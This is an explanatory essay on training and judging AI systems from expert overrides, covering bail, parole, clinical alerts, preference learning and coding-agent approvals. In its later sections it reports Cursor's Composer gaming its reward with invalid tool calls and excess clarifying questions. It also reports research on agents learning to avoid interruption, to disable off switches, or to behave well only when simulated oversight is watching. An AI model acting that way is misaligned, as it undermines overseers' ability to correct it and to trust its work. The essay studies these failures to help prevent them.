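The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The researchers built a model that predicted judges' release decisions from the recorded information alone. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, so whatever else they were considering was helping, while the weaker judges did worse than the model's imitation of them. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug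 use and what the defendant could afford.

The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, becoming stricter with unrelated defendants. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points at its lowest, according to a chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which issued the paper.

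This is a problem for training a model on overrides, because the better and weaker judges' logs would look similar, and the algorithm's data lacks most of the facts that made the better judges' overrides worth copying.

### Overrides in parole supervision

In parole, the authorities see an outcome for everyone, but only under the level of supervision the officer chose. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision from 6 to 8 and specialized supervision above that. The study used 8,352 cases with scores next to a cutoff, where people with similar scores got different recommendations. Officers chose stricter supervision than recommended in 1,254 cases and lighter supervision in 941.

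Within three years, police had arrested 62% of the parolees whose officers followed the recommendation, 55% of those given harsh overrides and 63% of those given lenient ones. After adjusting for recorded differences between parolees, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that harsh overrides reduced reoffending by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points, depending on which differences they included. Lenient overrides had no statistically significant effect on reoffending. They conclude that officers can identify people who benefit from stricter supervision, and can relax it for others without increasing crime.

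The evidence here is weaker than in the bail study, although the result appears to favor expert judgment. Assamidanov and Powell report that parolees got their officers at random, but their analysis compares parolees whose officer overrode with parolees whose officer didn't. To benefit from random assignment, they would have had to compare the caseloads of officers who override often with those of officers who seldom do. Their estimate instead depends on adjusting for recorded differences, so it has the same weakness as weighting.

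In Assamidanov and Powell's checks, parolees with harsh overrides had more violent convictions and fewer drug and property arrests than the comparison group, and were about a year older, so it isn't clear that they were more likely to be arrested again. This weakens their argument that the true benefit should be larger than their estimate because officers pick riskier people for stricter supervision. Adjusting for criminal history lowered the estimated benefit from 8.0 to 6.0 points, and unrecorded differences could account for more of the benefit.

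Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show that the recommendations were wrong, because closer supervision might reduce reoffending by six points no matter who received it. To credit the officers' judgment, a researcher would need to show that closer supervision did more for the people they picked than it would have done for the people they passed over.

### Reviewing a random sample of acceptances

When a reviewer can establish the right answer by looking at the case again, the hospital can find missed errors more directly by asking independent experts to review a random sample of accepted recommendations.

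If reviewers in the numerical example check all 1,050 overrides and a random 500 of the 8,950 acceptances, they should find about 22 missed errors in the sample. Each sampled acceptance represents 17.9 acceptances (8,950 divided by 500), so the 22 imply 394 missed errors. Adding the 600 correct overrides gives 994 errors, close to the true 1,000. This is inverse-probability weighting again, but it works here because the hospital set the probabilities itself by sampling at random, so information the original experts had but didn't record doesn't bias the estimate.

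With a sample of 500, the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 240 to 560 missed errors. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many reviews.

Even a low rate of reviewer mistakes matters, because so many of the accepted recommendations are right. If reviewers recognize every missed error but also wrongly fault 2% of the right recommendations, they add 171 false errors to the 400 real ones. It also helps to hide the original expert's choice from reviewers, since they might defer to it. Reviewers also need more information than the log contains. In the pneumonia case, a reviewer who sees only the chart will approve the amoxicillin, because the rash isn't recorded there.

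Having a second judge review a bail decision doesn't supply the missing outcome. The second judge can assess whether the decision was reasonable, but can't know what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### Withholding recommendations at random

A randomized trial can deal with unrecorded information without a second opinion. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The judge saw risk scores and a recommendation from an algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, in a random subset of cases and saw neither in the rest. The judge made the decision in every case.

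Nobody can see which defendants got cash bail unnecessarily, meaning that they would have behaved on a signature bond. But the trial can show whether recommendations made this more common. Because chance divided the cases, the share of defendants who would behave on a signature bond is the same in both groups. Each of them either gets a signature bond and behaves, which the court can see, or gets cash bail unnecessarily, which it can't. So if $G$ is the first share and $U$ the second, $G+U$ is equal in the two groups, and

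$$U_{\text{with}} - U_{\text{without}} = G_{\text{without}} - G_{\text{with}}.$$

If 60 in every 100 defendants get a signature bond and behave when the judge has no recommendation, but only 57 do when the judge has one, the missing three must be among those given cash bail. The recommendations therefore led to three more unnecessary cash bails per 100. The court still doesn't know who the three are, or how many unnecessary cash bails there were without recommendations. The trial measures the difference in error rates between judging with and without the algorithm, but not the total error rate of either.

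The method assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would not hold if the judge told them about it. It also assumes that recommendations in some cases don't influence decisions in others. This is harder to guarantee, since a judge who sees enough recommendations may learn how the algorithm works. The researchers used only the 1,891 cases that were first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible.

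In these interim data, the recommendations made no significant difference to how accurately judges decided, and they changed few decisions. The 2024 preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports counts showing that judges decided as the algorithm recommended in 69.9% of cases when they did not see the recommendation and 75.5% when they did. Most of the acceptances in such a court's log would therefore have happened without the recommendation. Recommendations can have more influence when the decision is close. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges got recommendations in only some cases, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

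Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the algorithm on its own would have done worse than the judges, mainly by imposing cash bail on too many people who would have behaved without it. Angelova and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The two studies covered different courts and algorithms, but part of the disagreement probably comes from what each measured. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared only how well the judges and the algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the algorithm at its own cutoff, which was stricter than the judges'. An algorithm that ranks defendants better than any judge could still do worse on that measure if its cutoff is too strict.

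## Training a model on overrides

The simplest thing a hospital can learn from overrides is when to stop showing an alert. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in two years of data from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The 139 alerts in the data had appeared almost 3 million times, and clinicians had accepted them 12.3% of the time. They trained models to predict whether a clinician would accept an alert, using 2,689 facts about the patient, the clinician and the setting. Given one accepted alert and one unaccepted alert, the best model ranked the accepted one higher about 92% of the time.

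A hospital could use such predictions to hide alerts automatically. In a test, an earlier model from the same group could have hidden 54% of medication alerts, but these included 430 that clinicians had accepted. Nobody can easily check why a filter like that hides a particular alert, so in the 2024 study the researchers turned the predictions into readable rules. For example, clinicians are less likely to accept a breast-cancer screening alert for a patient in hospice care, so the matching suggestion is to stop showing the alert for those patients. The researchers kept only rules for situations in which clinicians had turned down more than 98% of the alerts. After further statistical tests, 1,727 suggestions remained.

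Staff had already made changes that fully or partly matched 76 of these suggestions, and clinicians supported another 20 in interviews. Together, the 96 would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total. Two reminders account for 92% of that reduction, one to mark a patient as having reached their bed and the other to finish reviewing the patient's home medications. The 9.3% figure is therefore weak evidence on whether a hospital can safely remove warnings about dangerous treatments.

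The matches with staff's own changes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Vanderbilt holds monthly meetings about alerts with low acceptance rates, so the staff's changes and the model's output were partly based on the same dismissals.

Some suggestions were bad. One would have turned off an alert about suicidal patients for clinicians who logged in under a psychiatric consulting department. The clinicians interviewed said the department had no bearing on whether the alert was appropriate, and its staff might need retraining. The model could predict that clinicians would dismiss the alert, but it had no data on whether they should. It also couldn't tell rejected alerts from ignored ones, because the data labeled both "not accepted". Vanderbilt University Medical Center announced that the 96 changes would cut pop-ups "while maintaining patient safety", but Liu and colleagues say the effect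 on patients is unknown.

### Preference pairs

Pruning only removes recommendations. To improve them, developers can use preference learning, which treats an override as a pair of actions in which the expert's choice is preferred to the recommendation. In the pneumonia case, doxycycline is preferred to amoxicillin.

The usual way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives every option a score, which developers call a reward, and assumes that people usually but not always choose the option with the higher score. If $R(a')$ is the score of the chosen action and $R(r)$ the score of the recommendation, the probability of the override is

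$$P(a' \succ r) = \sigma\big(R(a') - R(r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the better option's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training starts from the choices in the log and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. If seven in ten doctors choose doxycycline for some kind of patient, the best fit puts doxycycline 0.85 points ahead. A real model calculates the scores from the patient's details and the treatment, so it can also score combinations that aren't in the log.

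Singh and colleagues build preference pairs from all three responses to a recommendation. A rejection ranks the clinician's alternative above the recommendation, and an acceptance ranks the recommendation above whatever would have happened without it. A modification gives a pair and also shows which way the system should move, as when a doctor halves a dose. They point out that a clinician can choose a treatment the system would never have suggested, which is an advantage over chatbot training, where people usually compare two answers that a model wrote.

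The plain formula has one set of scores for everybody, so an experienced internist's override counts exactly as much as a beginner's.

### When most clinicians override a sound treatment

Singh and colleagues worry that training on overrides can teach a system to stop recommending treatments that are good but difficult. In their main example, the system correctly recommends starting heart-failure patients on an SGLT2 inhibitor. But 70% of the clinicians have little experience with heart-failure drugs, so they override the recommendation and refer the patient to a cardiologist. The other 30% accept it. The plain formula scores referral 0.85 points higher than the drug, and the system stops recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

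Their remedy is to let each clinician's capability score, $\kappa$, change the formula:

$$P(a' \succ r) = \sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[R(a') - R(r)]\big), \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa.$$

Both constants are positive. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the clinician's choice is nearly a coin toss regardless of the scores, so the model learns little from it. The larger $\beta$ is, the more closely the choice should follow the scores. Singh and colleagues also multiply each response's weight in training by $\beta$. They put the inexperienced clinicians' capability at about 0.2 and say the skilled 30% will then dominate, so the model learns to prefer the drug.

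Whether this works depends on the two constants, and the paper gives no values for them. Suppose there are 100 clinicians and the skilled ones all have a perfect capability of 1. The training weights then add up as follows:

| Constants | Weight of an inexperienced clinician | Weight of a skilled clinician | Total for referral | Total for the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capability weighting | 1 | 1 | 70 | 30 |
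| $\beta_0 = 0.5$, $\beta_1 = 0.5$ | 0.6 | 1 | 42 | 30 |
| $\beta_0 = 0.1$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ | 0.28 | 1 | 19.6 | 30 |

The system keeps the drug only if $\beta_1$ is more than 2.5 times $\beta_0$. With milder weighting, the majority's lead shrinks but the system still drops the drug. Stronger weighting risks what Singh and colleagues call amplification bias. If the high scorers share a bad habit, the model picks it up faster than it would if every vote counted equally.

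The formula also describes inexperienced clinicians badly. It treats the least capable clinician as someone who chooses at random, and who would therefore override a sound recommendation about half the time and never more. But in an example from Singh and colleagues, 80% of early-career nurse practitioners override the recommended drug. They are consistently avoiding a treatment they don't feel ready to start, rather than guessing. It would make more sense to identify these as capability overrides, one of the five types, and exclude them from the treatment scores. The proposed system does give them less weight, but it first has to recognize them in the log.

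The basic idea of separating competence from preference predates Singh and colleagues, who believe they are the first to do so in this kind of training. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that estimated both the reliability of paid online workers and the scores of the items they compared. Shejole and colleagues' own model uses the same scaled formula but lets the weight range from 1 to −1, with −1 meaning that a worker reliably picks the worse option. A negative weight could fit the nurse practitioners' 80%, though it would be odd to treat their rejection of a drug as evidence in its favor.

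### Estimating scores and capability together

At the start, nobody knows either the right treatment scores or the clinicians' capabilities. Singh and colleagues would estimate them in turns:

1. Hold the treatment scores fixed and see how well they predict each clinician's responses. A clinician whose responses fit the scores gets a high capability score, and one whose responses don't fit gets a low one.
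2. Hold the capability scores fixed and recalculate the treatment scores, giving more weight to high scorers.
3. Repeat until the numbers settle.

This is circular, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The method rates clinicians as capable when the model predicts their choices well, and it trains the model on the choices of clinicians it rates as capable. Their own example shows how this could go wrong. They would weight all overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks of a deployment, so the model would learn to rank referral above the drug. In the next round, the model would predict the choices of the 70% who refer patients better than those of the 30% who prescribe the drug, so the method would rate only the first group as capable. Further rounds could reinforce this mistake.

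Two things might prevent this. First, Singh and colleagues base the initial capability scores on credentials and experience, although they give these scores little weight so that new data can quickly change them. Second, each score covers a whole field, such as heart-failure medication. Skilled clinicians could still earn the highest scores if most clinicians choose well in the rest of that field and the skilled ones choose especially well.

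Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, examine the same problem in training simulated robots from several experts' comparisons. Their method learns a reward and a level of trust in each expert together, and the trust can be negative. Changing the sign of every reward and every trust level leaves the predicted choices the same, so the data alone can't show whether the method has found the right answer or its exact opposite. Early in training all experts count equally, so the larger side sets the direction. In simulations, the method got the direction right in about 99% of settings in which reliable experts were the majority. Singh and colleagues' weights can't turn negative, which rules out the exact opposite, but in the 70% case the majority is still wrong.

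Singh and colleagues address the circularity by checking the finished model against patient outcomes that they kept out of training. If the actions it ranks highest go with worse outcomes, they reject the model and start again, relying more on the initial capability estimates. This safeguard is sensible, but those outcomes have the selection problems described earlier. If doctors refer their sickest patients to cardiology, the drug will look better in the check even if referral was right for those patients. Singh and colleagues say that the check needs proper causal analysis, which they don't develop. Slow declines in health are also less likely to appear in the data than hospital admissions. And if a model fails the check, relying more on the initial estimates means giving more weight to overrides from doctors with stronger credentials.

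The 70% case is still a thought experiment, and Singh and colleagues have not yet reported any test of the framework they promise will solve it.

### A competence score for every clinician

Singh and colleagues would update every clinician's capability score weekly. Some uses of the scores are helpful, such as showing an inexperienced nurse practitioner the drug recommendation along with the patient's kidney function, a dosing schedule and the date of the next blood test. The nurse practitioner might then start the drug safely. But Singh and colleagues also want a dashboard that shows supervisors which clinicians have gaps, in which fields, and whether the gaps are closing.

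Agreement with the current model is a poor measure of competence. Suppose a kidney specialist notices that the model recommends too high a dose for certain patients and overrides it every time. The overrides are correct, but they make the specialist's responses harder to predict, which lowers the specialist's score. The system then gives less weight to the overrides that could have fixed the model. A doctor who accepts nearly everything, however, looks predictable. Singh and colleagues recognize the danger of automatic acceptances but say that detecting them requires outcome data, which takes months to collect. Until then, clinicians who know how the score works have a reason to agree with the software, unless the hospital keeps the score from their managers.

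A more detailed version would separately score whether the clinician can carry out the treatment and whether the clinician's habits serve the patient's long-term outcome or the payment system. A board-certified doctor who refers heart-failure patients because their clinic has always done so would score well on the first and badly on the second. The second score is hard to assign to an individual doctor from the log, because it seldom shows why a doctor referred a patient.

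### Fewer overrides without better recommendations

If developers train a system to be overridden less often, it can end up making fewer recommendations, because a system that recommends nothing is never overridden.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 recommendations in the numerical example are for a sound but difficult treatment, and experts override 350 of them. If the retrained system stops making these 500 recommendations, experts override 700 of the remaining 9,500, and the override rate falls from 10.5% to 7.4%. But the system makes as many wrong recommendations as before, and 150 patients no longer get a sound recommendation that their doctor would have accepted.

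The mistake is also hard to reverse, because clinicians can't respond to a recommendation that no longer appears. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem. They imagine an organization that has taught its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiology. The clinicians override referral recommendations, so the system makes fewer of them. Some patients who needed a cardiologist get worse, but their records show only that their heart failure worsened, and the usual measures don't reveal a problem. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally bringing back low-ranked recommendations for testing, comparing the system with treatment guidelines, and tracking what it has stopped recommending.

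Showing less can also be an improvement. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its autocomplete feature on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain this with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

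$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by staying silent whenever $p$ is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying the two gives about 1% more accepted suggestions than before, if programmers typed the same amount. They seem to have lost little and avoided many interruptions.

This works for autocomplete because a programmer loses only a few seconds of typing when a suggestion is missing, but a missing warning in a hospital can do far more harm. At Vanderbilt's 12.3% acceptance rate, a 25% threshold would silence more than half of all alerts, perhaps including some that doctors rarely accept but that occasionally save a life. A better reward would penalize the system for staying silent when it should have warned someone, but the override log doesn't contain those cases.

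Training for acceptance can also change the kind of recommendations a system makes. GitHub originally designed its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many characters of each suggestion programmers accept and keep. An early version of the new training produced longer suggestions with too many code comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones. A medical system trained for acceptance could similarly drift toward recommending routine refills and blood tests, which doctors rarely have reason to reject.

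### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor also makes Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands for a programmer, and retrains it on users' responses several times a day. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor gives users the current version, collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from their sessions, and turns their responses into rewards. It adjusts the model to earn more reward, then tests whether the new version has become worse at anything important. If it hasn't, users get the new version and the cycle starts again.

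Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they come from real use. A programmer who undoes an edit is overriding the agent, so these results are some of the best evidence that training on overrides can improve a deployed system.

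During training, Composer also learned two ways to earn more reward without doing better work. To use a tool, for instance to read a file or run a command, Composer has to send a request in a set format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid request, so Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as failures.

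The other, less obvious problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward function never discouraged asking too much, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Engineers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward function until the share stabilized.

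A medical system could learn similar behavior. If developers discard override records with missing fields, training could favor outputs that tend to produce incomplete records. If they penalize only specific recommendations that doctors reject, the system could start producing vague advice such as "consider reviewing this patient's treatment", which contains nothing definite for a doctor to override.

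Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because real users complain when they don't get what they want. That is partly true, but Cursor's engineers caught the agent's excess questions by monitoring how often it made edits, which the reward did nothing to maintain. Cursor also had a great deal of data, and its users typically responded within an hour. A hospital may wait 90 days to learn how a patient did, and in that time a model updated on Cursor's schedule would go through more than 400 versions.

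Cursor kept finding such habits in the simulated training of its next model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions that the model began to put long reasoning into code comments, or to do everything through the command line. Engineers watch for new behaviors like these during training and add rewards or penalties as needed. This seems to work reasonably well, but they fix each problem only after someone has noticed it.

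### Learning to avoid interruption

An AI system could also learn to make overriding harder. AI safety researchers have studied this mostly for autonomous agents that a human may need to stop. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how such an agent could keep learning without learning to prevent or seek interruptions.

In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for bringing in a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The reward is right and the person only wants to protect the robot, but the robot learns from the interruptions to stay inside.

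Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Orseau and Armstrong compared two common ones, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, they move the estimate toward the reward $r$ just received plus the estimated value of what comes next:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

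Here $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$ slightly discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, even if the agent doesn't take it. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, including one a person forces on it. If we ignore the discount, Q-learning values being outside at 1, because the robot could have carried a box. Sarsa values it at 0.5, because it averages in the shutdowns. A robot trained with Q-learning therefore keeps going outside, while one trained with Sarsa stays in.

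Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run the agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but they fixed this with a small change: when a person interrupts, the agent updates its estimate with an action its own policy would have chosen instead of the imposed one. The proofs require that people don't interrupt every time at first, because otherwise the agent might never learn what happens when it isn't interrupted.

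They left open whether every kind of algorithm could be fixed so easily, and named policy search as a doubtful case. Policy search algorithms adjust the agent's behavior directly to increase its total reward. They include policy gradient methods, which Cursor used for its autocomplete model and for Composer 2's simulated training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) classifies policy gradient methods as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes helps.

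Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested four algorithms in a small grid world where the agent can press a button to disable its own off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning or a modified Sarsa left the button alone, while those trained with ordinary Sarsa, or with a method that keeps whatever behavior earns the most reward, tried to press it. In another test, a supervisor ran a simulation of the agent and stopped the real one if the simulated one cheated. In all 100 training runs, the reward-maximizing method produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and cheated in reality. Q-learning produced agents that tried to cheat in both, so the supervisor kept catching them.

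However, algorithms that ignore interventions can also ignore damage to themselves. In a third test, the agent could drink whisky that made its later movements erratic. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because they ignored anything that changed their actions.

This protection depends on keeping interruptions out of the reward, and training on overrides can put them in. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) does so deliberately. A person watches a robot and takes over when it does badly. The step just before the takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the robot can only do well by avoiding interventions. Luo and colleagues chose this reward because, they argue, people are better at noticing mistakes than at correcting them. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a crash, a self-driving car should learn to avoid that situation rather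 than to brake hard. On average, their method performed two to three times as well as the best methods that copy the person's corrections.

Luo and colleagues train with a relative of Q-learning, but the agent still has an incentive to avoid interruption because the penalty for it is part of the reward. Q-learning is indifferent to interruption only in that it ignores the actions people impose on the agent, which doesn't remove the penalty. The agent can reduce the penalty by making fewer mistakes or by making intervention less likely. Luo and colleagues' robots had no obvious way to stop the operator from taking over, but a system that advises doctors could, for example, make vaguer recommendations, explain them more confidently or stay silent.

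Developers can keep some of the protection by choosing carefully what they reward. In the pneumonia case, they could treat the override as a preference pair and train the system to score doxycycline above amoxicillin for similar patients, or they could penalize the system because the doctor rejected its advice. Both methods can change which drug the system recommends, but the penalty also rewards anything else that would have kept the doctor from overriding. Preference pairs are therefore safer, although a model trained on them can still learn from mistaken overrides and stop recommending a good treatment.

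## Judging a system by its override rate

An override rate depends on the experts as well as on the AI. Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $h$ the share of wrong recommendations that experts override, and $f$ the share of right recommendations that they override. Then

$$\text{override rate} = eh + (1-e)f.$$

This is one equation with three unknowns, so very different situations can produce the same rate. Suppose the numerical example describes Hospital A, while Hospital B has a worse AI and less vigilant experts.

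| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate ($e$) | 10% | 25% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden ($h$) | 60% | 30% |
| Right recommendations overridden ($f$) | 5% | 4% |
| **Override rate** | **10.5%** | **10.5%** |
| Correct overrides per 10,000 | 600 | 750 |
| Mistaken overrides per 10,000 | 450 | 300 |
| Missed errors per 10,000 | 400 | 1,750 |

Experts at Hospital B miss more than four times as many errors as those at Hospital A. Reviewing the overrides wouldn't reveal this. It might even mislead, because 71% of Hospital B's overrides are correct, compared with 57% of Hospital A's.

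Trends in the override rate are no more reliable. If the error rate at Hospital A doubled to 20% while the experts became more trusting and caught only 32.5% of the errors, the override rate would still be 10.5%. Even if the experts don't change, each extra percentage point of AI error raises the override rate by only $h-f$ points, which is 0.55 at Hospital A and 0.26 at Hospital B. The override rate is therefore least sensitive to a rise in AI errors where the experts are worst at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

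### Extreme rates and sudden changes

A very high override rate shows that something is wrong. If doctors override an alert 99% of the time, either nearly all the alerts are wrong or the doctors are rejecting nearly all the correct ones. A very low rate is harder to interpret because it could come from an excellent AI or from experts who have stopped checking.

Al Wahsh and colleagues used high and changing override counts to screen about 1,500 pop-up alerts at Mayo Clinic hospitals from January to June 2023. They left out drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts, ranked the others by number of overrides, and looked for any whose daily count had at least doubled or halved. They then showed the worst ones to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff, who discussed why people overrode them. (The researchers counted an alert as overridden if the user took no action, so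 their figures include ignored alerts.)

Eleven alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Eight of them had been stable throughout, including one that prompted doctors to verify a patient's home medications. Staff overrode 99% of its roughly 303,000 appearances. Doctors and pharmacists share this task, and the alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment when the patient's general problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient was in the hospital for something else. Staff overrode it 98% of the time.

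The panel blamed poor design for both, but it traced four of the eight stable alerts to regulations or documentation rules. A hospital may have to keep such alerts no matter how often staff dismiss them.

The other three alerts had risen sharply, but their override rate averaged 95.3%, almost the same as the 95.0% for the stable ones, so the researchers could tell new problems from old ones only by changes in the count. One of the three was the infection-isolation alert that surged around the end of the mask requirement. Interviews revealed further causes that no log would have contained. The bedside nurses who got the alert thought that monitoring isolation rules was somebody else's job, and many of them were new. The researchers recommended sending the alert silently to infection-control staff instead.

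### How often people stop AI agents

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Each request is a recommendation, and refusing it is an override. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%, so the override rate seems to have fallen from 7% to 3%. The agent may have improved, or users may have been checking less. Users can also tell the agent to stop asking about certain commands, which changes the mix of requests.

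Users probably don't check much. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree when they have something substantial to read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

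Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). These figures are self-reported, but people seem more likely to understate than exaggerate this kind of carelessness.

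Reviewing a request closely doesn't always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

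Anthropic measured $h$ directly with a seeded case, a test case with a known right answer placed among a person's ordinary cases. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

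If ordinary users were equally inattentive, a 3% refusal rate would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 22% of requests being dangerous. The true share is surely near the bottom of that range, but the refusal rate can't show this.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most permission requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. This comparison covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so Anthropic would also need to compare how often people and the check block safe ones.

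People can also override an agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), so they may be less careless than approvals alone suggest. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users watch for trouble instead of checking every step.

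This is plausible, although many interruptions don't correct an error. When Anthropic used its own model to classify the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, users had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements.

An override rate can vary tenfold depending on what counts as an override. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let the agent finish and then objected, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. A company could truthfully report an override rate of about 5% by counting only the interruptions, or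 about 50% by also counting the later objections.

The sessions also include a real case that resembles Hospital B. When the agent wrote almost all the final code, users kept 65% of what it produced, compared with 56% when people and the agent wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues note that this could reflect either better code or less scrutiny. A security scan found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the mostly agent-written code and 0.15 in the shared code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but less scrutiny seems a more likely explanation than better code.

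### Override rates as targets

A low override rate helps sell an AI system, and a high one can help show that people are overseeing it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a company might offer frequent overrides as proof. But if managers want a particular rate, their staff can produce it without making better decisions.

Suppose Hospital A wants a lower rate and makes doctors fill in a long form for every override. If the form halves both $h$ and $f$, the override rate falls from 10.5% to 5.25%. The AI is no better, and missed errors rise from 400 to 700. (One insurer reportedly held its staff close to an algorithm's predictions, a case that belongs with the discussion of managers and courts.)

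A target for high override rates has the opposite problem, because experts can meet it most easily by rejecting some sound recommendations. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The most demanding form of effective oversight requires experts to trust the AI when it is working well and intervene when it isn't, so a high number of interventions isn't evidence of success.

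Some organizations want an override rate that is neither too low nor too high. *Findings in Prison Classification and Risk Assessment*, a brief from the US National Institute of Corrections, covers scoring systems that help staff decide how securely to hold each prisoner. It recommends that staff use their discretion to override the score for 5% to 15% of prisoners. Hospitals A and B would both fall well within that range.

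The lower limit could also do harm if the scores were very accurate. Suppose a tool is wrong about only 200 of 10,000 prisoners, and staff override 120 of those wrong scores and 196 correct ones. Their override rate is 3.2%, so they need 184 more overrides to reach 5%. Only 80 wrong scores remain, so at least 104 of the extra overrides would be mistaken even if staff found every remaining error. The range makes more sense as a prompt to investigate, because a rate of 30% might mean the tool is out of date, and a rate of zero might mean staff have stopped thinking about the scores.

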